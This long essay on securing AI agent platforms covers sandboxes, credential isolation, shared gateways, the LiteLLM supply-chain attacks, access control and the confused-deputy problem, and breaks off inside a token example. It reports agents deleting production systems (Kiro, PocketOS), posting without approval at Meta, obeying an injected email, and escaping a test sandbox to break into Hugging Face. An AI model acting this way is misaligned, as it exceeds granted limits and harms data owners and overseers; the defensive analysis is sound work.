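People can overestimate how much a sandbox covers. Anthropic warns in its documentation that Claude Code's command sandbox does not confine MCP servers or the built-in file tools, which run directly on the user's machine. To confine these too, users must run all of Claude Code inside a stronger barrier. Whatever the barrier, the prompts and files that the model reads still go to the model's provider.

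Sandboxes also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. On a shared platform, many teams will ask for more access, and each request may seem reasonable on its own. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to enforce and audit AI agent permissions* (2026) promotes a product that logs every attempted connection and keeps each sandbox's permissions in a file that engineers review like code. Such a file would at least make it visible if permissions gradually loosened.

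For a coding agent, the most important gap in the sandbox is the pull request. Once merged, the agent's code runs in production with whatever access the surrounding program has. The sandbox gives no protection there, so Stripe depends on its tests and human reviewers.

### Keeping credentials away from the model

Flux puts the secrets a task needs inside the sandbox. A stricter design keeps them out, on the principle that nobody can steal a credential from a sandbox that never contained it (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2026). The open-source platform Agyn follows the stricter design, and each of its running copies serves one user and one task.

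When a message arrives, Agyn starts one container for the agent and separate containers for its tool servers. Each container has its own files and processes, so an attacker who takes over one tool server cannot look inside the agent or the other servers. The platform normally gives a credential only to the tool server that needs it, so the model can request an action but cannot read the credential.

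Agyn denies access by default. It issues a new cryptographic identity to each copy of an agent at startup and deletes that identity when the copy stops. The copy presents its identity whenever it connects to a platform service, and a policy lists the services it may reach. Separate permissions control which people may configure the agent or take part in its conversations.

Benkovich and Valkov conclude that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials or reach unauthorised services. It could still misuse the authorised ones. If hostile text causes the agent to request the deletion of a customer's record, the tool server will carry out the request with its hidden credential, making the server a confused deputy.

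Because Agyn keeps each conversation's files, a malicious instruction saved in one session could affect the next. A fresh devbox avoids this problem but loses unfinished work. Benkovich and Valkov also list unfinished parts of the design, including firm spending limits and finer network rules. Their only evaluation is a table comparing Agyn with four other platforms on seven features, in which only Agyn has all seven. They did not test Agyn against attacks.

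### Which work suits isolation

Code changes suit isolation unusually well. An agent can work on a full copy of the code, tests provide quick feedback, and nothing reaches customers until someone merges the result. Discarding a bad attempt wastes only computing time. DoorDash started Flux with automated code review because the task was frequent and engineers could easily judge the results. The platform now runs more than 25,000 reviews a week.

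Live operations are different because their purpose is to change the real system. Restarting a copy of a failed database does not bring back the original. Stripe itself uses a more predictable method for this work. *How Stripe uses graph search and state machines* (Mehta and Samant, 2026) describes an automated repair system that represents the company's databases as a graph and uses pathfinding algorithms to plan the recovery. The system has reduced alerts to on-call engineers by 30%, or about 200 a year.

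Work with customer records has the same difficulty, because a refund agent completely isolated from payments could not do its job. In the Stripe keynote, Rajpurkar demonstrated a customer service agent that could issue refunds of up to $100 without approval. It paid a $50 refund automatically, but Stripe's system blocked a $250 refund until a person approved it. The protection came from a limit on the action, which also applied to human staff.

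Some jobs can be divided into work done in isolation and work on live systems. An incident agent could reproduce a fault, write a fix and test it on a devbox without supervision. Applying the fix to the live service requires a credential for that service, and the possible damage then depends on what the credential allows.

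## The case for separate team runtimes on a small shared base

Stripe's minions each run on their own machine, but they all depend on one shared tool server and one set of build machines. Supporters of separate runtimes worry that when a shared part fails, it can fail for every team at once. A fault in a gateway like Uber's, for instance, could interrupt agents across the company. These supporters would have each team run its own agents, release its own code and pay for its own computing power. The shared layer would offer only a few services that rarely change.

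Shared layers can fail through ordinary faults, such as a bad release or an overloaded server, and Salesforce's experience is mainly with faults of this kind. Shared layers can also fail through break-ins, as in the 2026 attacks on the LiteLLM gateway.

### Salesforce's shared planner

Salesforce used to run its agents through one shared planner, the program that decides which steps an agent takes. Saraf's *Creating a Multi-Tenant AI Agent Platform Handling 7K+ Sessions Without Cross-Team Interference* describes three problems with this arrangement. The agents' code was tightly linked, so one team's mistake could break another team's agent, and engineers had to retest the whole system after even minor changes. The agents also shared computing power, so a burst of traffic to one could leave too little for the others. Finally, every change went through a single release process, so the more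 than 100 engineers who contributed to the planner had to coordinate each release even when their work was unrelated.

A team with one agent for one application avoids all three problems, but it has to build its own storage, tool connections and monitoring. Salesforce wanted to save teams from that work without making them share a planner. Its replacement, Bring Your Own Planner, lets each team write its own reasoning engine, the part that interprets a request and chooses the steps. Teams release their engines without central approval and add computing power as their own traffic grows.

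The two engines Saraf describes do different jobs. Agent-Coworker answers questions by searching sales records, reports and other company data. It handles more than 4,000 requests a day, takes 2.73 seconds on average, and uses several tools for 70% of requests. WaiiPlanner changes settings in customers' data systems, where some operations take minutes and a mistake could delete something valuable. It can perform 24 kinds of action and asks the user to confirm changes before making them. Its team had it ready for production in under four months.

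### What stayed shared

Salesforce's shared base still manages sessions, saves their state, streams answers to users, calls tools, and connects engines to AI models and company data. It also traces each request across services and labels costs by tenant. Teams use these functions through a small software kit.

The agreement between the base and an engine covers little more than how a conversation starts, continues and ends. Saraf calls this agreement one of the hardest parts of the design. If the base exposes too much of its internal workings, teams come to depend on them, and a change to the base can break their agents again. If it exposes too little, teams cannot build complex engines.

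Salesforce reports more than 7,000 active sessions, 14,000 to 15,000 requests a day, and platform overhead as low as 5 milliseconds per request. That best-case overhead is about 0.2% of Agent-Coworker's average response time. Salesforce also says teams no longer interfere with one another, but Saraf gives no count of outages before and after the change. The traffic is a fairly light test of whether teams compete for computing power, since 15,000 requests a day averages about one every six seconds.

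Some common points of failure remain, including the shared storage where all engines keep their conversations. Each record's key includes the tenant and session to prevent data leaks between tenants. If the storage becomes unavailable, the platform continues with reduced functions. That may be tolerable for a search agent, whose user can repeat the question. But WaiiPlanner also keeps its pending confirmations in this storage, so it would need to ask again before making any change.

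A fault in the software kit or the tool-calling service could still affect every team. But Salesforce has moved the engines, the part teams change most often, out of the shared layer, so a routine change to one engine should now be much less likely to cause a failure across the company.

### What the March attack exposed

Companies can run LiteLLM, an open-source model gateway, as a shared service, and developers also install it as a package inside other programs. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, points out that such a gateway holds keys for every model provider a company uses. Mozilla.ai promotes a competing product, but a gateway does need those keys to send requests to the providers.

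On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public library for Python software. The versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Their code searched the machines it ran on for cloud credentials, login keys, database passwords and environment variables, the settings where programs often keep their model keys. A company could therefore lose many secrets unrelated to AI models.

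The security company CloudSEK obtained about 434,000 files that it believes the attackers captured, and matched them to more than 2,500 organisations. The Hacker News (2026) explains that this total measures potential exposure and is not a count of victims. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, an AI-generated entry, wrongly gives the number of files as a number of software pipelines. In *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations* (2026), Kurmi counts slightly fewer organisations using CloudSEK's published data.

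Most of these organisations were exposed before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. The same attackers had already compromised Trivy, a security scanner that many companies run while building software. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) examined 2,188 organisations in the data and found that the attackers had begun collecting files from 2,085 of them (95%) before 24 March. The LiteLLM releases can therefore explain the first exposure of at most the other 103.

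The stolen secrets were also mostly ordinary ones. Kurmi counts 157 organisations that lost OpenAI keys, while 999 lost login tokens and 320 lost keys to Amazon's cloud. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* concludes that the campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure. The total of 2,500 is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a shared gateway is. It may also miss some gateways, because the data came mainly from systems that build and test software. The malicious versions of LiteLLM did cause harm, though. The AI recruiting company Mercor confirmed that they had affected it and said it had contained the unauthorised activity.

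### An agent platform with the owner's access

A second attack, in October, is better evidence for the argument about concentrated risk. The company behind LiteLLM ran an experimental internal platform whose agents proposed changes to the company's code. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) reports that the platform used a token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. The agents needed to open pull requests, but the token gave full control of every repository.

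The company had accidentally published a file containing the platform's master key in May. It noticed the mistake and removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October, an intruder used the key to take the owner's token, then used the company's release system to publish a malicious version of LiteLLM.

That version was available on PyPI for about two hours on 21 October. The cloud security company Wiz estimated that it was downloaded 49,000 times, Martin reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026). Someone was testing stolen cloud credentials within hours, although no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. The malicious code also collected keys for model providers from the gateway's database, according to Cornelißen's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026). One experimental agent platform with far more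 access than it needed had put other companies' gateways at risk.

### Failures without an attacker

LiteLLM's incident reports also describe ordinary faults that a shared gateway can pass on to every team that uses it. In April, a brief loss of the database could freeze the gateway for 30 to 120 seconds. Monitoring software then classified the gateway as down and restarted it, which turned a short database problem into a full outage.

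In September, a memory fault repeatedly shut down one customer's gateway processes over three days. The fault occurred only when a model provider kept returning errors while the gateway could not reach a temporary data store, a combination that a company might never have tested.

In July, a fault in two versions of the gateway stopped Claude Code from reusing stored prompts when it ran through one of Amazon's services. There was no outage and the answers stayed correct, but daily spending rose two to three times for the teams that reported the problem. With separate gateways, a company could have tried the new version on a few teams and noticed the extra cost before the rest upgraded.

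### One gateway or forty

Suppose forty teams each run their own gateway, and each gateway has a 1% chance of failing in any month. The company should expect 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 gateway failures a month, or roughly one every two and a half months.

Now suppose the company replaces them with one shared gateway. Specialists maintain it better, so its monthly chance of failure is only 0.2%. The expected number of team failures falls to 40 × 0.002 = 0.08 a month, one-fifth of the earlier figure, but each gateway failure now stops all forty teams at once.

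| | Forty separate gateways | One shared gateway |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected team failures a month** | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| **Chance that at least one team fails in a month** | 33% | 0.2% |
| **Chance that all forty fail in the same month** | Practically zero, if failures are independent | 0.2% |

Which arrangement is better depends on how much more harm it does when every team fails at once than when they fail at different times. If one team's failure does one unit of harm, the separate gateways' failures do an average of 0.4 units a month. The shared gateway reaches the same average only if a company-wide failure does 200 units of harm, because 0.002 × 200 = 0.4. That is five times the 40 units done by forty separate failures.

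A short outage would probably not reach that level, unless the teams needed their agents to repair the gateway. A break-in might reach it, because an attacker with forty teams' credentials could combine them, for example by reading customer records with one team's access and sending them out with another's.

Separate gateways limit the damage from a break-in only if they hold separate credentials. If each one stores the same company-wide key, an attacker can steal it by breaking into any one of the forty. If the failures in the example are all break-ins, the chance that the key is stolen is 33% each month, far higher than with the shared gateway.

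The example also assumes that the forty gateways fail independently, which is unlikely if they run the same software. SANS Internet Storm Center reports that Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments it monitors. Suppose a bad release adds a 0.1% monthly chance of bringing down all forty gateways together. The expected number of team failures rises only from 0.4 to about 0.44, but the chance of a company-wide failure rises from practically zero to 0.1%, half the chance with a shared gateway. To avoid this, teams would have to use different software or at least upgrade at different times.

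### Who patches forty gateways?

Supporters of central gateways reply that forty product teams would patch and monitor their gateways less well than one specialist team. The example depends on this assumption. If each of the forty gateways had the same 0.2% chance of failure as the shared one, the expected number of team failures would be 0.08 either way, and the shared gateway would have no advantage to offset the risk of all forty teams failing at once.

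LiteLLM's security notices from 2026 make the assumption plausible. One flaw was in the code that checks users' keys. Another could, under certain conditions, let someone reach the gateway's management functions without logging in. A company with forty gateways has to apply each fix forty times, and one unpatched gateway may be enough for an attacker. LiteLLM also warns that AI agents can help attackers work out an attack from a public patch before users have upgraded, so it plans to send fixes for the most severe flaws to organisations privately before publishing them.

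Replacing stolen keys is another job that teams can neglect. Some credentials from the March campaign still worked nearly five months later, according to TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*. A specialist team with one central store should find it easier to list and revoke the keys, although LiteLLM's mistake in May shows that specialists can forget too.

LiteLLM's official gateway image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, specified the exact version of each component and did not include the malicious code from the March attack. The people at risk had installed the package without choosing a version, or used other software that did so. It is easier for one platform team to require exact versions than for forty teams to agree to use them.

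Using the official image did not protect companies in October. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers distributed the malicious version as an image as well as through PyPI. Cornelißen adds that the labels "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to it, so a central team that automatically installed the newest official image could have exposed the whole company. Forty teams with different upgrade schedules would probably not all have installed it during the few hours it was available.

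Fast upgrades protect against known flaws but increase the chance of installing a malicious release. A company can reduce both risks by waiting a day or two before ordinary upgrades and making an exception for urgent security fixes. A one-day wait would have avoided both sets of malicious LiteLLM releases, which their distributors removed within hours.

A company can also keep maintenance central without running a single gateway. The platform team could build and test one gateway image, then release it to a few teams at a time. Each team would run its own copy with its own credentials. A traffic surge would slow only one team, and a break-in would expose only one team's keys. The company would pay for more machines, and the platform team's release system would become the shared part that most needs protection.

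This arrangement would make some checks harder, such as Sierra's check against mixing two customers' data. A team's own gateway could apply that check to the team's agents. But if one of them handed its work to another team's agent, that team's gateway would need a trustworthy record of what the first agent had read.

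## The case that ordinary access control is enough

The October attack on LiteLLM worked because agents that only needed to open pull requests held a token that controlled every repository. Some security specialists think most agent incidents come from permission mistakes of this kind. They would prevent these incidents with least privilege, the long-standing rule that a person or program should have only the access the job requires.

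Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes an agent as code that runs on a computer and calls other programs. On an employee's laptop, that code has all of the employee's files, credentials and network access. In AWS's cloud, it runs under a role, a named set of permissions. The cloud blocks any request the role doesn't permit, whatever led the agent to make it.

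An accident that Nolan (2026) describes in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* fits this view. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with Claude Code. A setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real, and it erased the live site, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He blamed himself for letting the agent both make and execute the changes, which removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

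### Insiders who improvise

In security, "insider threats" are people who do harm with access they legitimately hold. Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, applies the term to agents because they can improvise while using legitimate credentials. Rasmussen (2026) reports in *AI agents are the new insider threat* that Mrityunjay Gautam, the security chief of the grocery delivery company Instacart, calls agents "thinking entities" that companies can't secure like other software.

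An article in SC Media gives the example of an agent that sorts support email. It has its own credential and minimal permissions, and the company stores every secret safely. Then a message arrives with instructions to forward whatever the agent finds to an outside address. The agent follows them, even though nobody stole a credential and no identity check failed.

Limits on outside communication, like those Stripe uses, would block this attack, because an agent that sorts email doesn't need to write to arbitrary outside addresses. An agent that also answers customers is harder to protect, because an attacker could pose as a customer and ask for someone else's details. The company could let the agent open only the records of the customer who wrote in. But old emails and chat messages often mention several customers, and ordinary permissions cannot separate one customer's details from another's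 within a message. Sierra built its customer-data check to address this problem.

According to OpenAI, agents in one of its internal tests escaped their sandbox in July 2026, got onto the internet with no person directing them, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) uses the incident to introduce what it calls the AI insider. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, so they had more reason to attempt a break-in than an agent that files expense claims. Still, the incident shows that capable agents can find routes that the people who restricted them missed.

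Many of the people making the insider argument work for companies that sell products to address the risk. Cyera's series promotes its Agent Guardian software, and Rasmussen works for Okta, which sells identity management. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a survey of 600 security chiefs in which 95% of companies reported insider risk from agents. That survey came from Trellix, another security vendor. A company can also report a risk without suffering harm.

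### The AWS outage of December 2025

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS in mid-December. Four people familiar with the matter told the paper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers used. They said Kiro concluded that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the person operating them and gave them the same access. According to the report, the engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally requires before changes. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

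Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

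The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Amazon employees told the newspaper that Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools, had been involved in a separate disruption. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened, but elsewhere in Amazon.

Both sides say that an AWS cost tool went down in one region in December, that an AI tool was involved, that the engineer's access was too broad, and that AWS then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't give its own figure for how long it lasted, and its rebuttal doesn't address the report that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

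The Decoder writes that these safeguards, added afterward, seem at odds with Amazon's claim of simple user error. I think this is weak evidence, since companies also add safeguards after purely human mistakes.

Amazon's remedy, peer review, is an old control, so it supports the view that ordinary access control is enough. But peer review works only if reviewers can keep up with the agents.

Narrower permissions would have prevented this outage. If the role had not allowed anyone to delete the environment, Kiro's attempt to delete it would have failed with an error message. Removing the permission also protects better than Kiro's default of asking first, because Anthropic's testers rarely refused dangerous commands.

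Amazon argues that a person could have made the same mistake, but doesn't account for how often it might happen. Suppose engineers make 10,000 changes a month under a role that is too broad, and one change in 100,000 deletes something important. The company can expect an accident about every ten months. If agents make 100,000 changes a month under the same role with the same error rate, it can expect one every month. An old permission mistake can therefore become urgent when a company starts using agents, even if the fix stays the same.

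### Amazon's outages in March 2026

A second dispute began after Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour one that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document prepared for a meeting about the problems. The Financial Times saw two versions of the document and reported that the first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting.

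CNBC also obtained internal documents in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail site.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the underlying cause was that its systems let a user error spread further than it should have. It denied adding new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. Treadwell's plan doesn't necessarily contradict this, because extra checks on critical systems could apply to every change, whether or not the engineer used AI.

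The deleted reference suggests that someone at Amazon suspected a wider pattern, but it does not establish that AI caused the other outages. Amazon also didn't identify in its post which outage followed the bad advice, so it may not have been the six-hour one. It is also unclear whether the tool was an agent. In Roytburg's quotation of the post, Amazon blamed "an agent", but the text now refers to "an AI tool".

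By Amazon's own account, the AI tool didn't need permission to change the website because the engineer already had permission, so limiting the tool's access to production would have made no difference. Removing the outdated wiki page might have helped, and so would limiting how far one engineer's mistake could spread.

### Advice on a Meta forum

A similar incident happened at Meta the same month, which The Information reported from internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was meant only for the engineer, according to a report by The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*.

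A colleague followed the advice, which was wrong. For nearly two hours, engineers could access sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. The company said no user data was mishandled. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* adds that Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified issues that contributed to the breach, so the advice may not have been the only cause.

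Meta defended itself much as Amazon had, arguing in effect that a person could have given the same advice. A spokesperson told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, that a footer identified it as a bot, and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided the problem by knowing better or making other checks (Landymore, *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*).

That point is fair for the content of the answer, since people often post wrong answers on forums. It is less convincing for the post itself, which the engineer using the agent had not approved. Giving the agent read-only access to the forum would have kept the answer private. The engineer might then have noticed the mistake, or might have pasted the answer into the forum anyway.

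Limiting the agent's access to data would not have been enough. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, points out in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent needed no privileged access, only a person who trusted its output. The colleague acted much like a confused deputy, using their authority on behalf of a program that lacked it. Meta could have reduced the danger by requiring a second check on any change that opens sensitive data to more people, whoever suggested the change.

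The risk also grows with the agent's audience. An agent built for one application usually answers the person using it, but one that can post on a company-wide forum can mislead anyone who reads the post, including people with far more access than the person who started the agent.

### Cyera's collection of incidents

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) tried to collect enough incidents to find out which kind of failure is most common, since individual cases cannot show this. They work for Cyera, which sells software for protecting data and controlling agents and benefits if customers think the problem is large.

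The researchers gathered 7,246 public reports dated between September 2023 and May 2026 from incident databases, AI safety research, the security press and online discussions. They prompted Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the data, pick out relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to companies, including 188 in which an AI system did harm without an outside attacker.

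The 188 cases are not a sample of companies' agents, and nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. The collection therefore can't be used to calculate a failure rate or to tell whether agents cause more damage than employees do. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. Coding agents were spreading quickly at the time, so the rise could be due to more agents, more dangerous agents or more public attention.

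The classification is also loose. The three main categories contain 218 cases, which matches neither 188 nor 344, and the post doesn't explain the difference. The examples include stalled robotaxis and individual users' complaints about Claude Code. Halamish and Tokarev also attribute two AWS outages to AI tools without mentioning that Amazon denied this.

The collection is more useful as a list of ways agents can fail. Its largest category, real-world damage, has 137 cases:

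| **Type of damage** | **Cases** | **Ordinary control most likely to help** |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 | No permission to delete; separate backups |
| Disrupted services | 30 | Limits on changes to live systems |
| Hidden errors, such as invented records | 23 | Permissions help little if the agent must write records |
| Lost or wasted money | 19 | Spending caps |

The last column is an inference from the categories, because Halamish and Tokarev did not test which controls would have worked. It suggests that familiar controls could have prevented or limited many of the cases. The hidden errors are an exception because access rules can control whether an agent may write a record but not whether the record is true.

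The April 2026 failure at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, supports both sides of the argument. A coding agent that was supposed to work in a test environment ran into a problem with a credential, then sent the live infrastructure a command that deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old backup. The agent was improvising, since nobody had asked it to touch the live system, but it could delete the live data and the backups together only because a job meant for testing had permission to delete both.

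### Where permissions stop helping

AWS's own publications go further than Amazon's defence of Kiro in treating agents as different from ordinary software. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* calls agents a "qualitative shift in how software operates", because they plan and carry out sequences of actions on their own. In another post, AWS calls established security frameworks a strong foundation but tells companies to add measures specific to AI. Both statements can be true even if a misconfigured role caused the December outage. A role limits what an agent can do, and what is new is that the agent chooses its own actions within those limits.

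Monitoring agents closely, as a company might monitor insiders, is often too slow to prevent damage. In the Trellix survey, detection and response took an average of 15 hours, while the deletion at PocketOS took about nine seconds. For damage that fast, a company needs limits that apply before the agent acts and backups that the agent cannot reach. A company that treats agents as insiders therefore still needs ordinary access control for the actions that are hardest to undo.

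Other failures need more than access control. Sierra's gateway has to track what an agent has already read, because two permitted requests can be harmful in combination. To catch hidden errors, a company can have separate software check the result, as Stripe does when its build machines run the tests instead of relying on the agent's report. When an agent gives advice, the check has to apply to the person who acts on it, because that person's permissions determine how much damage the advice can do.

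## Whose authority an agent should act under

Before a company can limit an agent's permissions, it has to decide whose permissions the agent uses. When an engineer asks an agent to change a database, the database could check the permissions of the engineer, the agent, or a service account that many agents share. It could also check both the engineer and the agent, and allow only what both may do. The choice matters when the engineer and the agent have different permissions, because one may end up using permissions that only the other has.

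### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

Hardy (1988) named the problem in *The Confused Deputy*, using a story from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on language feature use in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

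The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to that directory, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the compiler was given its second permission. The compiler then had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which to use for a particular file. A special check for the billing file would have left other sensitive files in the directory exposed. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

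Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and gives permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for that file, and so could not give one to the compiler.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies the idea to agents. In its example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee can't open the HR database, but the agent can because it does administrative work. The agent answers the question. Unlike the compiler, an agent is also vulnerable to prompt injection.

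This can happen in few ways with a single-purpose agent whose users all have the same access. On a shared platform, people with different access use the same agents, and agents also call one another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission asking one that has it to act on its behalf. The second agent tends to comply, because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction. If forty agents can all call one another, there are 40 × 39 = 1,560 pairs of caller and possible deputy. Most of those pairs may be harmless, but the team that owns an agent doesn't control the other agent in each of its pairs.

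### Four answers to one request

A demonstration in Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) makes the four answers easy to compare. One of its five documents is open to everyone, and the others belong to engineering, finance, administration and HR. A user named Bob has access to the finance and administration documents. He uses an agent called summarizer-tech, which has access to the finance and engineering documents.

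| Authority the agent uses | Documents it can open for Bob | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| **A shared service account with access to everything** | All five | Bob can get engineering and HR documents that he may not open himself |
| **Bob's permissions** | Finance, administration, public | The agent can open an administration document outside its job |
| **The agent's own permissions** | Finance, engineering, public | Bob can get an engineering document that he may not open himself |
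| **Only what both may open** | Finance, public | Bob has to open the administration document himself |

Red Hat worked out the results for Bob alone and for the combination. The other two rows apply the same permissions to arrangements not in the demonstration.

A shared service account is the easiest option to set up. In *How we're rethinking work at Cloudflare with Cloudflare OS*, Rhea, Cloudflare's chief information officer, recalls a salesperson who wanted to build one AI application for the whole sales organisation and asked for production access to about a dozen company systems. If Cloudflare had agreed, everyone who used the application could have reached everything its credentials gave access to, unless the salesperson had also built reliable checks on each user.

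Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, simulated what happens when an attacker takes over one agent in such a system. Across 2,000 random scenarios in an artificial environment, the attacker could perform all 8,100 possible actions when the agents shared one broad credential, but an average of only 1.5 when each task had its own narrowed token. They work for VotalAI, which sells controls of this kind, and the gap follows largely from their assumption that the shared credential gave access to everything. The more useful result is that the number of actions open to the attacker grows with the company under a shared credential, but depends only on the task under narrowed tokens.

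If an agent uses Bob's permissions, Bob doesn't gain any access he didn't already have. In the simplest version, called impersonation, the agent passes along Bob's own token, and other systems can't tell the agent from Bob. But a hijacked agent then has all of Bob's access. The AWS interruption in December 2025 showed the risk of giving an agent all of a person's access, since Kiro had the same overly broad permissions as the engineer using it.

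Giving the agent its own permissions lets the company narrow or revoke them without affecting any employee. This approach suits an agent whose users all have the same rights. If their rights differ, the agent can become a confused deputy, as it would if it opened the engineering document for Bob.

The combination avoids both problems. Red Hat writes it as an intersection, the set of things that belong to both lists:

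**effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions**

Under Red Hat's approach, an agent with access to every department still can't open an HR document on behalf of Bob, a user who lacks HR access. When one agent calls another, the request carries only the permissions that the user and every agent in the sequence share, so adding an agent can reduce access but not expand it.

That can leave an agent with too little access. Suppose Bob's agent asks another agent, reviewer-ops, for a second opinion on the financial report. The reviewer has access to engineering and administration, but not finance. No department is common to all three, so the reviewer can open only the public document. The company could give the reviewer access to finance, but if teams solve every such failure by adding permissions, the agents' own limits will gradually stop restricting them.

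### How much less than the user

Cloudflare's rule is that using AI should never give people more permission in the company's main data systems than they have without it. If an employee shares an agent, it works with the recipient's permissions, not its maker's. Rhea adds that agents should have only the access they need, so the user's permissions are a maximum. The salesperson's application would have broken both rules.

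Michael Scott, the security chief of the data security company Immuta, argues that agents deserve less trust than the people who use them. In Zorz (2026), *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, he says an agent may finish a task in a way that nobody anticipated when granting its permissions. A person with access to an unused programming interface may never notice it, while an agent looking for a way around an error might try it. Immuta sells access controls, so Scott has a commercial interest in this argument, but the coding agents at Sierra behaved much as he describes when they found a token in a local database and carried on.

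David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends a stricter rule: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only the access the company would give the stranger. The rule came from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

This rule covers a case that the intersection misses. If an attacker sends an email instructing an agent to forward Bob's messages, both Bob and the agent may have permission to forward them. The attacker does not, but the intersection doesn't include the attacker's permissions.

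Much useful work combines untrusted text with private data. For example, an incident agent that lost access to server logs whenever it read a customer's ticket could not investigate the customer's problem. A company could split the job between two agents. One would read the ticket and return only an error code and a time, and the other would search the logs. This works when the important information fits a fixed format.

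### Uber's tokens, hop by hop

Uber built its identity system to identify both the person and the agents behind a request. In an example from Mathew and colleagues, an on-call engineer receives an alert and asks the Oncall Agent for help. The Oncall Agent passes the question to an Investigation Agent, which requests data through the MCP gateway.

Each agent runs inside a workload, a running program that Uber's infrastructure manages. The workload has a cryptographic identity, but that identity does not show which agent is making a request or on whose behalf. The agent therefore requests a separate token from Uber's Security Token Service before each call. It sends the workload's identity, the token that came with the incoming request, and the call's destination. The service checks the registry and issues the new token.

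| Hop | Who asks for the token | What the registry check proves | Destination | Expiry | Actor chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineer to Oncall Agent** | No agent; the engineer's own identity starts the session | No agent to check yet | Oncall Agent | Depends on the engineer's login | Engineer |
| **Oncall Agent to Investigation Agent** | Oncall Agent | Oncall Agent may run on Workload 1 | Investigation Agent | Within minutes | Engineer, Oncall Agent |
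| **Investigation Agent to gateway** | Investigation Agent | Investigation Agent may run on Workload 2 | MCP gateway | Within minutes | Engineer, Oncall Agent, Investigation Agent |

Simplified, and with invented times, the token for the last hop looks like this:

```json
{
  "issuer": "security-token-service",
  "audience": "mcp-gateway",
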